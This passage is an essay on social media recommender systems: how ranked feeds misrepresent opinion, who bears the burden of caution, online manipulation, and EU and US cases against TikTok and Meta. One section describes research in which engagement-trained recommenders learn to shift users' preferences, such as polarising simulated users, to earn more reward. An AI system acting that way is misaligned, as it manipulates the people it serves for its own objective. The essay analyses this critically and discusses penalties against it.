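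A friend's health advice is often no better, because she may care a great deal about the woman's headaches but know nothing about magnesium.

### Feeds that nobody ranks

Perhaps it is unfair to complain about ranking, since no feed is a neutral sample. Even a chronological feed rewards spam-like behaviour, as Moehring and colleagues point out. According to Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, research has often found that a tiny minority of very active users produces the vast majority of political content. Users' choices about whom to follow also distort what they see. Kristina Lerman and her team found that when popular people have a trait, others perceive it as much more common than it is, according to USC Viterbi. For example, if one person in twenty runs marathons and everybody follows that person, running marathons will seem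 far more common than it is.

Brundage and colleagues show how badly posts can misrepresent public opinion even without any ranking. In their example, half of a population holds view A and half holds view B, but two thirds of one platform's users hold A. Of 900 users, 600 hold A and 300 hold B. If two thirds of the A group post their view but only one third of the B group do, 400 people post in favour of A and 100 in favour of B. A reader then sees 80% support for A, although only half the population holds that view.

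So she couldn't safely treat a chronological feed as a sample either, because the rule about typicality applies to every feed. Some feeds can still be more misleading than others, because ranking can increase or reduce the distortion already there. If a ranker picked posts for A twice as readily as posts for B, their share would rise from 80% to 89%. If it picked posts for B four times as readily as posts for A, the feed would be split evenly, like the population. Ranking could therefore make a feed more representative than a chronological one if somebody chose the criterion for that purpose, but ranking by predicted engagement would do so only by luck.

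Chronological feeds also have the practical advantage that users can understand how they mislead. The woman can see that a shop posts twenty times a day and allow for it, but a ranker's threefold bias towards one kind of post is hidden from her.

### If the measured effects are small

The experiments on attitudes mostly found small average effects or no detectable ones. Alarming totals can also look small in context. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation* gives the example of posts by Russian trolls, which reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

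There is even evidence that people already follow the rule not to take rank at face value. If so, they hardly need to be told it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on a copy of Reddit's page of popular posts. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, but people didn't find a post any more relevant, trustworthy or well made because it was near the top.

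Small effects are a serious objection to alarm, and they limit how much effort caution deserves. But the rule is about what a recommendation is evidence of, so small effects don't count against it. A stopped clock is no evidence of the time, even if it makes few people late. We would also expect small effects if most people already ignore recommendations.

The experiment also does not rule out the mistakes that matter most here. Participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices, though it clearly affected them, so people may not notice how much a feed directs their attention. Chan and Saha asked about the qualities of posts, not how common a view was, whereas engagement ranking on Bluesky changed people's beliefs about others. They also tested a page of trending posts, and people may infer more from a recommendation that seems meant for them.

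Research on search engines gives some reason to think that rank can mislead people about quality. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) cites earlier research in which trust in Google's ranking led people to click on the top links whether or not they were accurate or relevant. But people who search usually want an answer to a question, while the woman on the bus is mostly passing the time.

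### Who should bear the burden

Telling users to be careful can be a way of excusing platforms from responsibility. If the woman sees 200 items a day, checking each for five minutes would take nearly 17 hours. Milano and colleagues object to leaving protection to users because it places "undue burdens" on them and protects them unequally, depending on how much they know about the technology. Users also give up some privacy when they use the controls, because filtering out a subject reveals to the platform that it may distress them.

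Miller and Record offer a standard for how much effort to expect of a user. They hold that a belief is justified only if the person formed it responsibly, by doing what she practicably could to get it right. If you phone a colleague to ask whether a letter has arrived, you expect her to look through the post, but you don't blame her for missing a letter that has slipped behind a desk. Technology changes what is practicable. Judges once decided sprint races by eye, but that was no longer good enough for close races after the photo-finish camera arrived.

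The woman can't inspect Instagram's ranking, so she isn't to blame for failing to. But she can compare what she sees with another source, and Miller and Record think that because this is fairly easy, users are typically responsible for doing it when a belief requires such care. Their claim seems right for the magnesium but far too demanding for the rest of her evening. The rule is less demanding than their claim. Most of the time she only needs to avoid drawing a conclusion, which takes no time. She has to check something only before she acts on it, and only if acting on a mistake would have serious consequences.

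Still, the objection wins on the question of who should fix the problem. The user can't change the criterion or make its effects visible, and the platform can do both. Moehring and colleagues propose duties of this kind, including the following:

- Publish the input data and weights of the ranking, and the measures by which the company judges the teams that design it.
- Offer an easily accessible choice of recommender systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value to the user, and honour the preferences people set.
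- Give children the long-term version by default, or a feed without personalisation if the platform knows too little about what is good for them.
- Continuously keep some users out of design changes for 12 months or more, publish the combined results, and let an independent auditor check them.

Outside the United States, they would make long-term value the default for adults too, and have platforms publish a representative sample of the public posts people see in a typical session.

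The proposals on defaults would bring the criterion closer to what people want. They would do less to make suggestions true, since a false belief about magnesium can satisfy someone in the long term. The published sample would help outsiders see what feeds contain, but to calculate that hostile posts are 2.5 times as common as they should be, they would also need a sample of the posts that the ranker could have chosen and didn't. The year-long comparisons would catch slow harms that a two-week test misses, but like shorter tests they would largely miss any effect on what authors post.

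A cheaper measure would be to tell users, next to a suggestion, how it was selected. The study of fund advertisements and Enke's reminder both suggest that a short note there might do more than a campaign to educate users. Under a health video, it could read "chosen because people like you watched similar videos; nobody has checked the advice". Nobody seems to have tested such a note on a real feed, and people might stop noticing it within a week, as they do with cookie notices.

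Some of the burden would stay with the woman even if platforms did all of this. Before she takes the magnesium, somebody has to check whether it is safe with her other tablets, and Instagram has no record of those.

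## Manipulation and autonomy

Suppose the magnesium is safe with her other tablets and her headaches stop, so she has no complaint about the advice. She may well still feel used if she learns that Instagram notified her about the video at ten past two in the morning because it had recorded that she opens nearly every notification it sends when she can't sleep.

The argument about evidence concerns what she can infer from a recommendation, but she is now objecting to how Instagram got her to watch. A feed could recommend only accurate, enjoyable videos and still influence people in ways they would resent. A source can also mislead people without manipulating them, as a broken thermometer does.

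Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between persuasion and coercion. Persuading a user to put down her phone means giving her reasons, such as her early start tomorrow, while coercing her means making a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative. Manipulation leaves her free to refuse but bypasses her judgement. It therefore threatens her autonomy, roughly her ability to run her life by reasons she accepts as her own.

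### What makes an influence manipulative

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to "covertly influence another person's decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Such manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the loss of autonomy the deeper harm. One of their cases, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), is advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document suggesting that the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it didn't let advertisers target people by their emotional state.

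Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks manipulation can be entirely open. A mother who sighs "don't worry about me, I'll eat alone" hides nothing from her son. On Klenk's account, she manipulates him if she chooses words that will make him stay, without caring whether they show him a good reason to. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

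A nudge is a way of presenting options that influences people without forbidding anything or changing prices much, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. The legal scholar Karen Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) gives that name to steering by software that is personal and constantly updated, as if the canteen rearranged its shelves for each customer based on what she took yesterday and what worked on people like her. This steering needn't be manipulative. For example, drivers welcome a satnav that uses their position to guide them home.

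Alfano, Carter and Cheong (2018), in *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization*, describe how seduction can change the way people see themselves. A seducer may tell someone that he can see what she secretly wants. If she believes him, she starts to interpret her feelings that way, and his claim becomes true. Technological seduction can be top-down, when designers organise a site so that visitors adopt its categories. It can also be bottom-up, when software bases its suggestions on the behaviour of the user and people like her. Farah, who thought her feed had detected something conservative in her, had half accepted such a suggestion.

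These accounts give different verdicts on some familiar techniques:

| | Hidden, and exploits a weakness | Indifferent to the person's reasons | Hypernudge | Seduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | Partly: she sees the next video start, but may not notice that inertia keeps her there | Yes, if the company chose it only to raise viewing | Only if her data determine what plays next | Only if she takes the choice as a sign of who she is |
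| Endless scrolling | Partly: few people notice that a page has no end | Yes, on the same condition | The ranked posts are, the scrolling isn't | Possibly, if the posts keep suggesting the same thing about her |
| Notification timed for a sleepless night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the message tells her what she is like |
| A novelist's cliffhanger | No | Only if the suspense adds nothing to the book | No, every reader gets the same page | No |

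Autoplay shows why Klenk's test is hard to apply from outside a company. Most people who put on an album want the second song to follow the first, and a company that turned on autoplay for that reason isn't indifferent to what its listeners want. Another company might turn on the same feature because its experiments showed that tired people don't reach for the remote. We can't tell the two apart without knowing why each company made its choice.

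The definition that requires secrecy has a different problem, because a message can hide nothing and still be objectionable. Suppose the notification had read "You can't sleep, and people who can't sleep open this app." At two in the morning she might tap it anyway, and she could still reasonably object the next day. Klenk's account explains why, but it also covers a café that plays cheerful music so that customers stay for another coffee, which hardly anybody minds.

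It seems best to say that the indifference Klenk describes makes an influence manipulative, and that the weakness it exploits is a large part of what makes the manipulation serious. Secrecy makes the manipulation worse because it stops people from defending themselves. By this standard the novelist is usually not manipulative, because readers of thrillers want suspense. The baking videos that cut off before the cake comes out are more doubtful, because they are ranked highly for keeping the woman watching after she would like to leave.

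### Whether software without intentions can manipulate

Instagram's software may try sending each user notifications at different hours and keep the hour that gets the most opens. For a woman with insomnia, that could be two in the morning, even if nobody at Instagram decided to disturb her and nothing in the software represents sleeplessness. If manipulation requires an intention, it isn't obvious whose intention this would be.

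One answer is that it belonged to the designers, who chose to reward only opens. But they intended to get more opens, and may never have learned why that hour worked. They resemble a manager who pays his sales staff only by commission and doesn't ask how they sell. Most of us would excuse him for a week or two, but blame him once complaints came in.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, about design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld these changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. A company that builds such a safeguard can't say it was unaware of the risk. But companies withhold safeguards from some users to test whether they work, so the test alone doesn't prove indifference. How long TikTok left those users without the safeguard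 would matter more.

The other answer is that manipulation doesn't need an intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post by Klenk published by Cardiff University, sets aside accidental influence and looks for manipulation within the rest, which can include the influence of recommender systems. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen. The orchids intend nothing, but the resemblance isn't accidental, because plants that fooled more wasps left more descendants. Software that tests different hours for sending messages and keeps the one that gets the most opens selects its timing in much the same way.

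This second answer seems right about whether the woman was manipulated. The software kept that hour because of its effect on her, regardless of whether the hour was good for her. But software, like an orchid, can't be held responsible, so who owes her an apology still depends on what people at the company knew or could easily have found out.

### Making people easier to please

A recommender system might gain by changing users' tastes as well as by exploiting the tastes they already have. Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that if engineers train a system to maximise engagement over a long period, and what it shows people changes what they like, the system has an incentive to give them preferences that are easier to satisfy.

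Suppose a feed shows a woman ten posts about local politics every day. She reacts to four in ten moderate posts but only three in ten partisan ones. But if she saw only partisan posts for 20 days, she would become partisan and react to six in ten of them.

| How far ahead the system looks | Total reactions if it shows moderate posts | Total reactions if it shows partisan posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 3 |
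| 30 days | 120 | 120 |
| 100 days | 400 | 540 |

A system that maximises engagement over one day shows the user moderate posts and leaves her politics unchanged. One that maximises it over 100 days makes her a partisan, though nobody instructed it to, because 20 days of low engagement lead to 80 days of high engagement. With these numbers, changing her politics increases total engagement only if the system plans ahead for more than one and a half times as long as the change takes. If the change took a year, the system would have to plan more than 18 months ahead.

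Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often, an example of what Evans and Kasirzadeh call "user tampering".

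The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed, so the result shows what such software would learn if real people responded the same way. Real people seem to change more slowly. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved political opinions only slightly, and only among people who had been avoiding it. But political opinions may be unusually hard to change. Someone could develop a taste for tool-restoration videos in a weekend, and experiments on attitudes would not detect it.

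Changing what people like isn't always wrong. Piano teachers do it, and the incentive to increase engagement could lead a music service to teach its listeners to love opera. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose penalising a system only for changes that go beyond "safe shifts". Engineers would define these shifts, for example as the ways a person's preferences would have developed without the system's interference. In the example, a penalty of two reactions for every day the user spends as a partisan would cut the total from 540 to 380, so the system would do better with moderate posts, at 400. In their simulations, systems with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

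The method depends on estimating how a user would have changed without the system, which nobody can observe. People can also develop badly on their own. If a user was already becoming bitter, a feed that didn't alter this would count as safe under this rule, and one that cheered them up might be penalised.

### How far ahead real systems look

Most published ranking systems predict what a user will do with an item in the next few seconds or minutes. X's formula, for example, includes no prediction of what the user will do next month. Such an objective doesn't reward giving up a reaction now to get more later, so the system gains nothing by planning to change a user's tastes. It may still change them by accident, because the user's responses affect what it recommends next.

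Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimise for long-term rewards. Kuaishou used it to train OneRec, but the reward came from predicted reactions to the videos OneRec was about to show. A 2019 paper on YouTube's recommender by Minmin Chen and colleagues describes counting rewards over 4 to 10 hours. A recommender trained this way can favour a video that leads to another video, but the period is far too short for the 20-day scheme.

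Some other companies optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Qingpeng Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Kuaishou has used in its main app, which learns to shorten the total time between a user's visits over many sessions. At Spotify, Lucas Maystre and colleagues (2023) trained podcast recommendations on outcomes that take weeks or months to appear. In A/B tests, this worked much better than relying on short-term signals. The objection that real systems optimise for the short term therefore holds for X's published formula but not for the whole industry.

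Both teams judged success by how often people came back or how much they listened. If a listener still follows a podcast two months later, the companies' figures would look the same whether she found something she was always going to love or the recommendations changed her.

A company can also pursue long-term engagement without a model that plans ahead. If it tests a hundred rankings that optimise only for immediate engagement, runs each for three months and keeps the one with the best retention, it may pick one that happens to make people easier to please. This search is slow and clumsy compared with training a system for that purpose, but companies have been testing rankings for more than a decade, and few outsiders have looked for this effect.

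### The European Commission's cases

Regulators have mostly avoided asking whether anyone intended to manipulate users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to health. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can therefore act against a harmful design whatever its designers intended.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The features at issue were endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission said that these put users' brains into "autopilot mode" and that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night.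 It wanted TikTok to disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

A similar case against Meta followed in July. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission asks Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but doesn't specify how much less.

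The Commission's third case deals most directly with ranking. In November the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over what it calls the rabbit hole effect, in which the more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. The videos needn't become more extreme, so this is closer to a narrow feed than to a rabbit hole in the usual sense. Officials told Martin that they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". They think watching hundreds of these in a row is harmful, even if one may be harmless.

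The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies worked poorly. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that TikTok gave more weight to how long users watched something than to their requests to see less of it, which is close to what Klenk means by indifference.

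TikTok would have to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and stop using viewing time as a signal. That would help the woman who watched the brain tumour video to the end because it frightened her. It wouldn't end ranking by engagement, since TikTok could still use likes, comments and shares. Twitter's 2023 formula gave its highest positive weights to replies, not viewing time, and its ranking still amplified anger.

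TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right because the investigators are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

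All three findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission could still drop or narrow each case. If it confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

### Two proposed European laws

The Commission proposed two laws, the KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

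The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend things to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Nearly every large platform already mixes in some surveys or quality labels, so a lenient reading of "solely" would require few changes.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to adults as well. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act has similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by older consumer and data protection laws. The new ban would cover every trader with an online interface. Because it depends on an interface's likely effect, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive or manipulate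 consumers.

Consumer law usually protects people when they decide to buy something, but users often pay nothing to scroll. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Under the proposal, getting a user to stay for another twenty videos could therefore break the law in the same way as tricking them into a subscription.

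The Commission wants to let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that the proposal leaves too much to users, though she welcomes much of the rest. The Commission's own case against Meta supports this objection. It found that time limits did little because people could easily dismiss them, and that parental controls worked only for parents with the skill and patience to use them. An off switch that people have to look for will probably be no more effective.

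Changing the features one at a time may also miss the cause. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that addictive designs predictably stem from the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If so, a company that has to remove endless scrolling will look for another way to keep people on its service. The proposal partly addresses this, because it would let the Commission add new manipulative designs to a blacklist without a new law.

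In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Counting lost time means deciding which hours people regret and which they enjoyed, and a record of viewing can't show that. Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the texts, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

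### American juries and a settlement

The US federal law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over harm to children have focused on how the platforms are designed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers had argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay harmed her mental health.

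The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial cause of one woman's harm, but thousands of other plaintiffs still have to prove their own cases. The verdict also doesn't settle whether a recommender system counts as design. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain, but a recommender picks particular posts, so a complaint about its choices can look like a complaint about what other people wrote. The companies can make a similar argument about scrolling, since it wouldn't keep anyone awake without the content of the posts.

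In the same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about children's safety, including the danger from sexual predators, so it provides little evidence about ranking.

TikTok has settled with Alabama, but no court decided who was right, so other states can't rely on the settlement as a precedent. Commission officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into TikTok's recommendation system as their own case. They were promoting that case at the time, but the recommendation system is indeed harder to change. A company can quickly add a pause to an endless feed, but to stop using viewing time it has to find another way to guess what people want.
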